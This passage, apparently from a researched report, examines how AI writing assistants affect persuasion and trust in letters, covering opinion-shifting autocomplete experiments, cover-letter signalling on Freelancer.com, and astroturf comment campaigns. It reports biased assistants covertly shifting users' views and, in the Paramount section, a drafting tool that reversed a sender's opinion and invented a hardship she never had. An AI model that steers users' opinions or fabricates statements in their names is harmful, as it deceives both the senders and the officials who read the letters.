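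In a survey afterwards, 35% of people who had written unaided said they thought social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had favoured it. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the unaided group to about the 58th percentile. The change is modest, but people had written only one short post.

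Only 10% of people who already agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, as did only 30% of those who disagreed with it. Most people in both groups said the assistant had not changed their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for participants' opinions before the experiment, and they couldn't tell whether writing with the assistant changed people's views or just reading its arguments did. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, working with Jakesch and others, filled both gaps in a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Its two experiments had 2,582 participants (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

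In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. On a five-point scale, those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its view than people who wrote unaided. Another group saw the AI's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect than the assistant.

In the second experiment, researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people and then, weeks later, had them write about one of four topics. Folhapress' *Em teste, sugestões de IA em texto influenciam opinião de autores* (2026) reports that the assistant's suggestions opposed the death penalty and letting convicted criminals vote, and favoured genetically modified crops and fracking. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier positions towards those in its suggestions, while those who wrote unaided did not. This makes it hard to argue that the groups had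 differed from the start.

Refusing the suggestions offered little protection. About 31% of participants in the first experiment and 35% in the second rejected them, according to Folhapress, and Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the shift included people who had accepted none. Because these people chose to refuse, comparing them with the unaided writers is less reliable than the main result. Telling people about the bias before they wrote, or explaining it afterwards, did not reduce the shift either. About three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

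The researchers measured only short-term effects, so nobody has yet shown how long the change lasts. Williams-Ceci also told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to find the cause. People may work out what they think from what they have just written, or adjust their opinion to match it. Or the assistant's arguments may be the first to come to mind when they answer the survey.

### Agreeing instead of thinking

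In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens while people write. They interviewed 19 people who had just used an opinionated assistant to write about social media, replaying each session on screen and pausing to ask what the person had been thinking. They also analysed 1,291 of the sessions from the 2023 experiment.

The assistant's suggestions appeared while people were still working out what to say. People stopped to read them, and from then on mostly decided whether they agreed. Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing". One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but ended up accepting criticism of it because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Another agreed with the assistant that social media was harmful but said they would probably have given a different reason.

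Suggestions are easy to agree with, because most people would accept far more true statements about a topic than they would think to make themselves. The assistant selects which of those statements come up. One interviewee insisted that the AI hadn't influenced the writing, because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions."

Senders tended to keep the assistant's ideas when they edited its drafts. They replaced "however" with "but", shortened sentences, or cut a word that overstated a claim. They also added examples from their own lives to support points the assistant had raised. An official reading such a letter would reasonably infer from the personal story that the point was the sender's own. Even senders who rejected a suggestion sometimes argued against it, so they still wrote about its topic.

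The same thing happened in the larger set of sessions. People wrote more about the topics the assistant raised, even after accounting for the text they had accepted from it. People with an assistant also covered a narrower range of topics than people without one. Many letters could share a slant in this way even if every sender wrote in good faith.

On average, people took 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, because they spent so long reading its suggestions.

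Some interviewees resisted the suggestions. A trained writer found that they hardly ever went where the writer wanted, and typed fast to stop them appearing. Others accepted them. One read the first few in full, came to trust them, and then began pressing tab without reading to the end. So a sender who checks the opening of a letter may not check the rest as carefully. Mor Naaman of Cornell, who worked on all three of these studies, told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help, so that he knows the original idea was his.

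### A sincere signature

A resident who has changed her mind while writing a letter to an official still signs it sincerely. If the official phones to check, she will confirm that she sent it, that she agrees with it and perhaps even that she chose the words. The call would expose a forged letter, but in her case it would only make the official more confident in what she sent.

This isn't necessarily bad. People also get opinions from newspapers, friends and leaflets, and some participants may have learned something true about standardised tests. But a leaflet usually names its publisher, whereas most people with the biased assistants thought they were getting balanced help. If a sponsor supplied such a tool, neither the sender nor the official receiving the message would discount its arguments as coming from an interested party.

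The experiments probably overstate how much today's campaign tools change people's minds. Most of these tools give the supporter a finished letter, which is more like reading a list of arguments than writing with an assistant, and in the experiments the list had the weaker effect. People who click on a campaign's link also mostly agree with it already, so they are more likely to pick up the sponsor's reasons or preferred remedy than a new position. The researchers deliberately set their assistants to argue for one side, which ordinary writing assistants do less, but a campaign tool that starts from the client's default message has much the same kind of setting.

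### Signing without feeling like the author

Senders can also put their names to text that doesn't feel like theirs. Fiona Draxler and colleagues at LMU Munich had people write postcards with or without an AI that seemed to imitate their personal style, then upload them with a title and an author's name. According to LMU's summary, *Who wrote it?* (2023), the more people had contributed to a postcard, the more they felt it was theirs. Yet a number of them named themselves as the author of a postcard that the AI had written and that they did not feel was theirs. The researchers call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

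A postcard commits the sender to little, and an upload form with a box for the author's name prompts people to enter their own. Still, the result shows that people can easily put their name on a text without feeling that they wrote it, which matters more for a condolence letter than for a parking appeal.

People can also agree with a text that doesn't feel like their own. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, heavy users of AI were significantly more likely to say that the writing was less creative and not in their voice. Writers in Röttger and colleagues' study often said that the AI had expressed their opinion better than they had. A person could say both about the same letter.

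Some people reword AI's suggestions because they are uncomfortable using them unchanged. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees felt that leaving a suggestion as it was would be "copying", and so reworded it, but admitted that the ideas stayed the same. Rewording makes the message sound more like the sender and the AI's part harder for a recipient to spot, while leaving the AI's argument in place.

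Draxler and colleagues want people to have simple ways to declare what they and the AI each contributed, and some reward for doing so. Senders currently have an incentive to hide the AI's role, because readers think less of those who admit that AI wrote a personal message.

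## What employers did when tailored writing became cheap

Recipients can't tell which letters AI wrote if senders don't say, but they can change how much weight they give to all letters. Employers have a strong reason to get this right because they pay the people they choose. The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people hire remote workers for short jobs such as building a web page. Workers name a price, called a bid, and write a short proposal that serves as a cover letter. In April 2023, the site gave some workers a button that writes the letter for them.

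### Why a tailored letter meant something

Before language models, it took time to write a letter tailored to a particular job. *Making Talk Cheap*, by the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, measures that time using click records from a job site, covering about 61,000 coding jobs posted between 2021 and mid-2024. Before ChatGPT, workers took an average of a minute and a half from opening a job post to applying. When workers took longer, their letters were more tailored, even among letters by the same person. Workers who spent longer on the application were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

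Employers couldn't see how much time an applicant spent on a letter, but they could infer it from the letter, much as Spence's employer infers productivity from education. They needed this signal because many applications can arrive at once. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says that around 60 can arrive within a few minutes.

To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model answer nine questions about each letter. Five were about its fit to the job, such as whether the worker had read the post, avoided stock phrases and understood the task. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, English and tone. The first five counted double, but scored zero if the letter was nearly a copy of another the worker had sent. Total scores ran from 0 to 18. Before ChatGPT, employers favoured workers whose letters scored well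 on fit, but showed no detectable preference for those who scored well on the other four questions.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used a simpler measure on jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They compared the words in each letter with those in the job post, giving rarer words more weight. Scores range from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same mix of words). Before the site introduced its tool, a letter one standard deviation more tailored was 17% more likely to win the job.

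A letter can score well on this measure by repeating the job post. One employer wanted a scrolling section on a WordPress site and said that a particular way of switching it on would be "even better". A letter drafted by the AI tool presented this suggestion as "my solution". The letter scored 0.54, compared with an average of about 0.11 before the tool.

### What the button did to the letters

Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, and employers could not see who had it or used it. This allowed Cui and colleagues to use a difference-in-differences design, in which they measured how much tailoring changed among workers with the tool and subtracted the change among workers without it over the same period. The change among workers without the tool is roughly what would have happened anyway.

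OpenAI released GPT-4 a month before the tool appeared, which complicates the estimates because workers on paid plans may have been quicker to use GPT-4. Cui and colleagues assumed that GPT-4's effect had settled within that month. On this assumption, access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations. People with access wrote most of their letters without the tool, so the effect of using it was much larger, at 1.31 standard deviations. These results hold even if the assumption is fairly far off. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback, meaning a private chat with the employer, by about 5%, but that result was fragile.

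Workers who had tailored their letters least gained the most from the tool, which narrowed the gap between them and more careful applicants. Users generally added little of their own and sent more than three-quarters of the tool's letters within a minute of clicking the button.

### How employers responded

Cui and colleagues then looked at the whole market, with about 5.8 million applications to 114,000 jobs. Before the tool arrived, applications with letters one standard deviation more tailored were about 0.5 percentage points more likely to be called back. Roughly 7% of applications got a callback, so tailoring had been a useful clue but never a decisive one. After the tool arrived, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the site calculates from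 past work and reviews, strengthened by 22%.

The 52% fall is a simple before-and-after comparison. The difference-in-differences design shows that the tool changed the letters, but it can't show that the tool alone changed employers' behaviour, since ChatGPT was spreading at the same time. *Making Talk Cheap* covers a longer period and suggests that both ChatGPT and the tool contributed. Employers' response to tailored letters began to weaken after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and weakened further once the site had its own tool.

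Galdin and Silbert also estimated how much less a worker would have to charge to gain the advantage that a better letter would give.

| Letters for coding jobs | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score (0–18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Value of a letter one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of one more point | about $9.20 | about $3.30 |

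These estimates come from employers' real choices, not simulations. The last row divides the estimated effect of a point by the estimated effect of a dollar. The estimates cover different months from Cui and colleagues' results but come from the same website, so the two studies support each other less than studies of two separate markets would.

Tailoring scores varied more than before, so employers didn't stop caring about tailoring because all the letters had begun to look alike. They stopped because a tailored letter no longer helped them predict how well a worker would do. Before ChatGPT, hired workers with more tailored letters were more likely to finish with five stars, but by 2024, Galdin and Silbert could find no such link. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted a good result almost as well as before, but employers could no longer infer that time from the letter.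 Among letters written with the site's tool, those that took longer scored lower.

### Discounting without detection

When tailoring stopped separating good applicants from bad ones, employers relied on it less, whoever had written the letter. Cui and colleagues found that the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36% even for letters written without the site's tool. Employers could make this change without identifying AI-written letters, the ability that Kreps and Kriner's experiment tested in legislators.

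Some of those letters were probably written with ChatGPT, so the 36% doesn't measure the fall for purely human writing. The link fell further, by 70%, for letters written with the tool. Cui and colleagues think employers may have recognised some of them. But the same pattern could appear even if employers didn't suspect AI. If they look for signs that a worker understands the job, a letter that repeats the job post won't impress them, even if it scores well on word overlap.

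It is less clear how employers learned to adjust. In Spence's model, employers learn from how their hires turn out, but most employers on Freelancer.com hire for a single project, and the weight they gave to tailoring fell within the first month. Employers who had hired on the site before cut that weight by 51%, compared with 28.5% for those who hadn't. Cui and colleagues suggest that experienced employers noticed the change more because they knew what applications used to look like. Newcomers could still have heard about ChatGPT or wondered why so many applicants wrote so well.

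It is hard to say whether employers discounted tailored letters by the right amount. In 2024 they still gave each point of tailoring about a third of its old value, although tailoring no longer detectably predicted a good result. That seems too generous, but the estimate of predictive power comes from only 1,659 hired workers, and tailoring could have kept up to about half its old predictive power without the study detecting it.

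### What careful writers lost

Workers who still wrote every letter themselves lost much of the reward for it, because employers couldn't tell which tailored letters had taken any effort. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a worker whose letter scored three points above a rival's could once charge about $28 more and have the same chance of getting the job. By 2024, that advantage was worth about $10, on jobs where the average winning bid was around $108.

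Newcomers had the most to lose from the shift towards work histories, because they had none. A good letter had been one of the few ways a capable beginner could compete with someone who had fifty reviews.

Recipients who know about AI may still reward good human writing if they can recognise it. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially weaker ones, but did not get applicants more interviews. The improvements were mostly in the standard parts of the letter, which matter less to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued high-quality human-written letters more. A careful writer might therefore do better with a recruiter who knows that applicants use AI than with one who doesn't, if the letter contains something AI would not have supplied.

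Cowgill and colleagues measured the loss to the recipient in experiments where job applicants and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with or without ChatGPT. The researchers knew each person's experience, so they could check evaluators' judgements against it. When the writers had access to ChatGPT, evaluators' errors rose by 4% to 9%, and their demand for more expensive evidence, such as background investigations, rose by 6% to 9%. However, evaluators became more accurate when judging people from non-English-speaking countries. ChatGPT helped the experts in this group more than the non-experts, presumably because limited English had kept them from showing what they knew. An employer who discounts all fluent letters would lose that gain in accuracy.

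### A simulated market without letters

The data don't show how able each worker was, so they can't show directly whether employers began hiring worse people. To estimate this, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT and then removed the letters from it. The model works as follows:

1. Each worker has a level of ability and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a bid and how much effort to put into the letter. Effort comes more easily to abler workers.
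2. Employers see the bid, the letter and facts such as the worker's reputation and country. They can't see ability, so they estimate it from the letter and those facts.
3. Real hiring decisions show how much a lower bid or more effort improved a worker's chances. Galdin and Silbert work backwards from each worker's choices to the ability and cost that would have made them worthwhile.
4. They then estimate how much employers will pay for ability. One standard deviation more of it is worth about $52.
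5. Finally, they take the letters away, let workers choose new bids, and calculate whom employers would hire.

In this simulated market, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. They can't use reputation and the other visible facts in place of the letter, because those explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Employers therefore choose more by price, which also hurts able workers because they tend to have higher costs. Able workers with the highest costs lose the most and are hired 24% less often.

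Average pay falls by 5% and workers as a group are 4% worse off, even though they no longer put effort into letters. Employers lose almost nothing, because they hire less able workers but pay them less.

These figures depend on the model. Galdin and Silbert inferred ability largely from how long people spent on applications and had no independent test of it. The simulation also treats letters as worthless, though real employers in 2024 still gave them some weight, and it doesn't let employers adopt new checks. Galdin suggests some in the Tuck School of Business article, such as live tests or hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. The 19% and 14% therefore estimate the effect of losing the signal completely, a greater loss than has occurred in the real market.

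In the real market, Cui and colleagues found no clear change in how many jobs led to an interview, a hire or completed work, or in what workers charged. This is reassuring for the market as a whole, but it doesn't show which workers got the jobs. Even in the simulation, the share of jobs that employers fill falls by only 1.5%. AI may also have helped less able workers finish coding jobs they would once have failed. The study covered only about five months after the tool appeared, and the researchers warn that markets without such detailed work histories could fare worse.

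### How far this carries over to officials

As discussed earlier, legislators might keep trusting letters long after they should because they rarely find out whether a letter was sincere. The hiring data make that a little less likely, since employers adjusted within weeks, mostly without seeing how new hires turned out. Legislators' offices also read many letters side by side, and experienced staff know what the mail used to look like. But the employers who adjusted most had hired someone on the site before and seen the result, and offices have no similar experience with the people who write to them.

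An employer who stops trusting letters can still fill the post from the same fifty applicants by looking at their reviews, past jobs and prices. An official seldom has any such record of a constituent. Discounting every letter also has a different effect in each case. It changes how the employer ranks the applicants, but a legislator who uses letters to judge how much the public cares may conclude that it cares less than it does.

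A legislator also has less reason than an employer to judge letters carefully. An employer who misreads a letter may pay for bad work, but a legislator will probably never hear about it if she dismisses a sincere one. The resident who spent an evening on her letter about the water bill loses out, as the careful applicant did on Freelancer.com, but she can't make up for it by lowering her price.

The biggest difference between job applications and letters to officials is what AI drafting can hide. Employers already knew that every applicant wanted the job, so AI drafting hid only the applicant's effort and ability, and employers could correct for that by trusting all tailored letters less. When a sponsor's tool drafts a letter to an official, it can also hide whose interests shaped the argument. Trusting all letters less would limit the damage, but the official still wouldn't know in which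 direction the letters were biased or which ones a sponsor had helped write.

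## Campaigns that sent AI-drafted letters in real people's names

Sponsors already organise letters to officials through tools that can hide who shaped the argument. In 2025 and 2026, campaigns sent letters in the names of real residents to regulators, county commissioners and a state attorney general, using platforms that advertise AI drafting. News reports usually described these as AI campaigns, but only one organiser has acknowledged that AI helped write the letters. In the other cases, the more serious dispute is whether the people named ever agreed to write.

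| Campaign | Who paid | Did AI draft the letters? | Did the named people agree? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Coast air district, 2025 | Undisclosed | The platform denies it | Of five who answered a check, two confirmed and three denied | The board rejected the rules |
| Bay Area air district, 2025–26 | A business group | The organiser denies it | At least 10 said no | The board kept the rule but set a later start |
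| North Carolina gas pipeline, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | At least two said no | Commissioners suspected a larger campaign |
| Paramount merger, 2026 | Undisclosed | Yes | Users could review a draft before sending it | The attorney general settled, and the group closed the tool |

### Twenty thousand emails to the South Coast air district

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board considered two rules to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the rules aimed to raise heat pumps to 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and would charge manufacturers $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. People could still buy gas heaters. The agency estimated that the rules would save about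 2,500 lives.

The agency usually gets no more than a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it got more than 20,000 emails against the rules, all through CiviClick, the platform that varies a client's default message. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign and has not said who paid for it. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra. Sempra owns Southern California Gas (SoCalGas), which publicly opposed the rules. This connection is a good reason to ask whether SoCalGas paid for the campaign, but it doesn't show that it did.

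Klink has been more open about the method. In a sponsored article that Takemura quotes, he said CiviClick guaranteed certain results, met its targets early in both rounds of outreach, and knew which local people would respond to the message. According to the Los Angeles Times, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its "database of advocates".

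If each email came from a different person, about 4% of the people contacted took part. The board heard from those 20,000 people but not from the other 480,000, some of whom may have read the message and disagreed. The total depended heavily on how many likely opponents the campaign could afford to contact. The board could learn from it that some opposition existed, but very little about how common that opposition was among 17 million residents.

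### Whether AI wrote them

The Los Angeles Times reported in February 2026 that an AI-powered platform had generated the emails. Clevinger denied that AI wrote the letters, but only after the article was published. He said clients can use AI elsewhere in the product, such as to describe a campaign on its web page. He also said confidentiality agreements kept him from explaining how the company had produced the letters or found the people who signed them.

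Many later accounts ignored the denial. A March press release from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, still described the comments as AI-generated. CleanTechnica reprinted it as *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. The group's Dylan Plummer told Takemura he was "highly skeptical" of Clevinger's claim. Nobody has produced evidence that a language model wrote these letters, though Plummer's suspicion is understandable because the company calls itself "AI-powered" and won't describe what it did.

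CiviClick could have varied the messages without AI. Its advertised features include "auto-randizing" messages and unlimited subject lines, according to Wilkins in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*. The company sells these features as part of an AI message generator, but much simpler software can shuffle ready-made sentences.

Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that agency staff examined the emails' language patterns and metadata, the technical information attached to each email. They found the submissions suspect but did not conclude that AI had written them. One email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his agency had drafted. Several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick address.

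Neither oddity proves much. A platform that sends mail for its users might well use its own address. The thank-you looks like a careless drafter's mistake, whether the drafter was a human or an AI, though a resident could also have misunderstood who was on which side.

### Whether the named people agreed

The two confirmations and three denials mentioned earlier were the only replies that agency staff received from the 172 named senders they contacted.

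Three denials justify an investigation, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many of the emails were falsely attributed. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would deny sending a message runs from about 15% to 95%, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 of the 20,000 emails.

The five were not a random sample either. People who found that a stranger had used their names may have been angry enough to reply, which would make forgery look more common than it was. Or they may have ignored an odd email about a letter they never wrote, which would make it look rarer. The agency told Takemura that it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch, which seems right.

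Clevinger's suggestion that people might have forgotten sending a message is plausible, since it took only two clicks. CiviClick could probably test this, because it should have some record of users' requests to send messages. If it released those records for the three people who denied writing, with their permission, the agency would learn far more than it would from another round of emails to strangers.

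The number of forgeries matters a great deal to the people whose names were used, and perhaps to a prosecutor, but it may have had less effect on the board's impression. Even at the top of that range, about 1,000 real people would have objected, which is hundreds of times the usual number of comments.

### What moved the board

The board rejected the rules 7 to 5, so two switched votes would have reversed the result. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said in his sponsored article that the platform had "made the ultimate difference".

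Both sides have reasons to exaggerate the emails' effect. Klink and CiviClick sell campaigns like this one, so they benefit if clients believe the emails won the vote. Supporters of the rules would rather have lost to a fake campaign than to real opposition. The insiders have less obvious motives, but the reason they gave was the unusual volume of emails. That volume gave the board cause to notice the emails, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their vote.

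The board was under other pressure too. Klink said almost 40 local governments, nearly 100 business and community groups and a Democratic candidate for governor opposed the rules. SoCalGas and its allies had urged mayors and other officials to write, testify and pass resolutions against the rules, and Takemura reports that they spread misleading information as they did so. Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades* reports that SoCalGas described its outreach as a regular part of any rulemaking.

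The board also faced legal pressure. An early version of the newspaper's story, republished as Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, notes that in 2023 a federal appeals court struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. In the weeks before the South Coast vote, the region's U.S. attorney warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. A board member could have voted no to avoid a lawsuit without having read any of the emails.

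About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online. Legal Planet's *Why Do Heat Pumps Have a Bad Rap?* (2025), written by a sceptical listener, reports that the critics included Orange County realtors and Chamber of Commerce lobbyists. Many opponents complained about the cost of the new appliances and of upgrading their homes to run them. Janet Nguyen cited the cost of appliances as her reason for voting no.

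The emails repeated a complaint that the board was already hearing in person and from named organisations. They may have made the opposition look broader, which may have reassured a member who was already wavering. Bergan expects such messages to matter less on well-publicised issues, and this issue was well publicised by June 2025. The emails probably helped the opponents, but the evidence doesn't show that the rules would have passed without them.

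The board sent the rules back to a committee, which had set no date to reconsider them when Takemura wrote in March 2026.

### Eighty-five emails in the Bay Area

A much smaller campaign around San Francisco provides better evidence that somebody used people's names without permission. Board members of the Bay Area Air District received emails calling for more study of the economic effects of the district's rules. The Common Sense Coalition, organised by the business group Bay Area Council, sent the emails through a platform called Speak4. The council's members include Chevron and the Western States Petroleum Association.

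The emails went straight to board members instead of into the public record. They became public when the Energy and Policy Institute, a utility and fossil-fuel watchdog, obtained 85 of them through a public-records request. The San Francisco Chronicle's *‘This was forged’* then reported that residents denied sending them. At least 10 people told the newspaper that they had not written or authorised the emails in their names, according to a Sierra Club press release that CleanTechnica reprinted as *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents’ Identities*. One of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, called the letter "an invasion of privacy".

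If the 10 people are right, at least one in nine of these emails was falsely attributed. The true share could be higher, because this counts only the people who denied sending an email when a reporter asked. Most of the 85 may still have agreed to take part.

Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, goes too far in writing that concerned residents did not write or send any of the 85 messages. A message isn't a forgery just because it was sent through a company's software, as nearly all advocacy email now is. The organisers deny using AI, although Speak4 advertises AI-written letters, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). Their denial doesn't address the complaints of people who say they never agreed to have messages sent in their names.

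Green found lobbying disclosures showing that Chevron gave the council about $150,000 between April and June 2026. The council did not answer her questions about what the money was for. Its spokesman instead defended its general position that heavy regulation of refineries raises fuel prices and that incentives work better than mandates. The payment may have supported the council's continuing campaign against the district's rules, but it can't easily explain these emails, which the newspaper had already exposed by March.

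The emails asked for more economic analysis, which a resident worried about the price of a new water heater could reasonably support. According to Green, environmental advocates say the council wanted extra studies for all of the district's future rules, which could also help refineries such as Chevron's in Richmond. The Sierra Club adds that the law already requires the district to analyse economic effects. A resident could sincerely sign such a letter because of her heating costs and also help a refinery with a rule she had never heard of.

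In the spring of 2026, the district's staff recommended postponing the water-heater rule by a year, and the council claimed victory. On 4 November, the board kept the rule but moved its start to January 2028 and gave some flexibility to low-income households and people with difficult installations, according to Sierra Club's *A Breath of Fresh Air. Bay Area Residents Win Again* (2026).

Unlike the South Coast board, this one voted after the press had exposed the emails. Its members could discount them and had months to hear from the other side. That may have helped the rule survive, but the two boards also differed in their members, their rules and the pressure on them.

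### Commissioners who wrote back

In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails that seemed to come from constituents who supported a gas pipeline. The people they wrote to had not sent the emails and did not know what the commissioners were talking about, as E&E News reported in 2025 and Takemura recounts. CiviClick was also involved in that campaign.

These replies were an accidental check on the campaigns, because a campaign that uses a person's real name and address risks a reply reaching someone who knows nothing about the letter. But most letters in the Cornell experiment got no reply, and an office that only counts its mail would not learn that the named person hadn't written.

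### Requests for an investigation

In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the South Coast emails. They wanted to know who had paid for the campaign, whose identities it had used and whether anyone had broken the law, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney* (2026). Bay Area groups made a similar request to Bonta and three district attorneys in March. Later that month, the Sierra Club sent a letter in which 22 state and local elected officials asked for an investigation into both campaigns.

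Takemura reports that nobody had opened a formal investigation by mid-March. Searches found no later announcement of an investigation or charges in either case, though a prosecutor may have begun investigating without announcing it. The cases have had a more visible effect on legislation, since the legislator who introduced a California bill on AI and public comment cited both.

An investigation could answer questions that agencies and reporters can't. An agency can ask people whether they wrote to it, but it can't make a platform explain where it got their names or make a consultant identify a client. Most of the people asking for an investigation supported the rules that the emails attacked, which is a reason to treat their accusations carefully, but the question of who paid is just as important.

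### A draft that reversed its sender's opinion

In August 2026, five months after those requests, Bonta himself became the target of a letter campaign. He and 11 other state attorneys general had sued to stop Paramount Skydance from taking over Warner Bros. Discovery. A new group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians asking them to write to him in support of the merger. The texts warned that Paramount might leave California and take thousands of jobs with it, a threat that news outlets had attributed to Paramount's chief executive, David Ellison.

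The group won't identify its donors. Its spokesman, Tanner Kelly, said the campaign operated independently of Paramount, according to The Intercept's *This Mysterious “Astroturf” Group Popped Up to Defend the Paramount Merger* (2026). Warner Bros. Discovery denied funding the texts, and Paramount did not respond. Kelly also founded Influent, the company whose AI drafted the group's letters.

Rachel Antell, an archival producer for documentaries who opposes the merger, tried the tool on 20 August and described the result in The Contrarian. The site suggested that she write about a time when she or someone close to her had lost a job or struggled to make ends meet. She typed 14 words thanking Bonta for working to "BLOCK THE MERGER and save media jobs", and took a screenshot.

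A draft then arrived in her email account under her name, ready to send. It said that finding consistent work had once "felt impossible", which she had never mentioned, and ended by urging Bonta to drop his opposition to the merger.

This is one participant's account, and she is a committed opponent who deliberately gave the tool a contrary answer. But Kelly confirmed the essential point, writing to her that she had "uncovered something that should not have happened", according to her second article in The Contrarian. He also said that thousands of real Californians had taken part, and objected that she had knowingly entered an advocacy campaign and answered as she did to see what would happen.

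His objection has some force. A group with a public position has no duty to write letters for the other side, and few opponents of the merger would go to its site for help. But the group could have told Antell that it only helped supporters. Instead, its tool wrote a letter as if she were a supporter and put her name on it.

Antell suspects that the group had set the conclusion before she typed anything, much as Jakesch and colleagues did with their opinionated assistant. That would explain the result, but so could a simple failure to handle unexpected answers.

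### The check that senders provide

As a last safeguard, the site let people review a draft before sending it. This worked in Antell's case. She noticed at once, as most people would, that the letter contradicted her, and she didn't send it.

Invented memories are a bigger worry. A merger supporter who typed one line would get a draft whose conclusion she agreed with, and she might leave in a hardship she never had, especially if something similar had happened to a friend. In a study by Röttger and colleagues, writers left most AI drafts unedited. Nobody has reported how many people sent Bonta a letter with an invented memory.

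Kelly told Antell that the group had strengthened its safeguards to stop the system "inventing or inferring personal details". The change, as she quotes him describing it, would fix the false memory but not the reversed opinion. Her later attempts to use the tool produced a notice that the survey had ended, so the group seems to have closed it.

Closing the tool doesn't affect letters that people have already sent. Antell asked the group to check participants' earlier answers against the drafts and to tell participants to reread what had gone out in their names. The group's website had no such notice when she wrote her second article. Only the group could easily compare the answers with the drafts, since Bonta's office would have the letters but not the answers people had typed.

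The same group had earlier campaigned in Knoxville, Tennessee, against an ordinance to remove surveillance cameras made by Flock. According to a resident whom Antell cites in The Contrarian, people who answered the website's questions in favour of the cameras had a message sent straight to the county commission under their names. Those who opposed the cameras or were undecided apparently didn't get that option.

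If this second-hand account is accurate, the group gave people no chance to correct the message. But it could have misled the commission even if the tool had stated each person's views accurately. Suppose 100 residents answer the questions and 70 of them oppose the cameras. If the group sends letters only from the other 30, the commission gets 30 sincere letters in favour and none against. Each sender would confirm their letter if the commission phoned, but the letters together would still give the wrong impression of what residents think.

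### What the letters to Bonta achieved

Bonta and the other states settled with Paramount in September, bringing a two-month legal fight closer to its end, according to NPR's *California Attorney General Bonta says states made demands in Paramount-Warner deal* (2026). The settlement is very weak evidence that the letters worked, though sponsors of letter campaigns like to cite such outcomes. Ellison was threatening to move the studio, and California's governor, the mayor of Los Angeles and the politician Xavier Becerra had all called for a settlement.

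Manfredi (2026), in *Rob Bonta 'Vehemently and Respectfully Disagrees' That He 'Caved'*, reports that Bonta said neither the threat nor those calls influenced him. Few officials would admit to giving in to pressure, so his denial doesn't settle whether they did. Still, it would be surprising if letters from strangers swayed him when the governor could not.

### Fake people and borrowed ones

Antell compares the Paramount campaign with the comments that the Federal Communications Commission received in 2017, when it proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. Of 22 million comments, nearly 18 million were fake, according to The Contrarian. There were about 900 times as many fake comments as South Coast emails, and they were sent years before ChatGPT was released.

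The article adds that the broadband industry wanted to give the commission's chairman "volume and intellectual cover", and that it worked. The commission did repeal the rules, but it had proposed the repeal before the comments arrived, so they can hardly have persuaded it. They could still provide cover, because an official who already wants to do something can cite the comments as public support. Discounting gives no protection in that case, because the official doesn't want to discount them.

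According to Antell, the 2017 campaign faked the senders, whereas the 2026 campaign recruited real people and invented their reasoning. The second method is slower for a sponsor, because someone has to answer a text message and press send. But it is also safer, because a recruited sender will probably confirm the letter if an investigator phones.

The South Coast and Bay Area cases look more like the older abuse of using people's names without permission, at least where people say they never agreed. Their complaints would be just as serious if a human had written every letter.

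### Help with a planning objection

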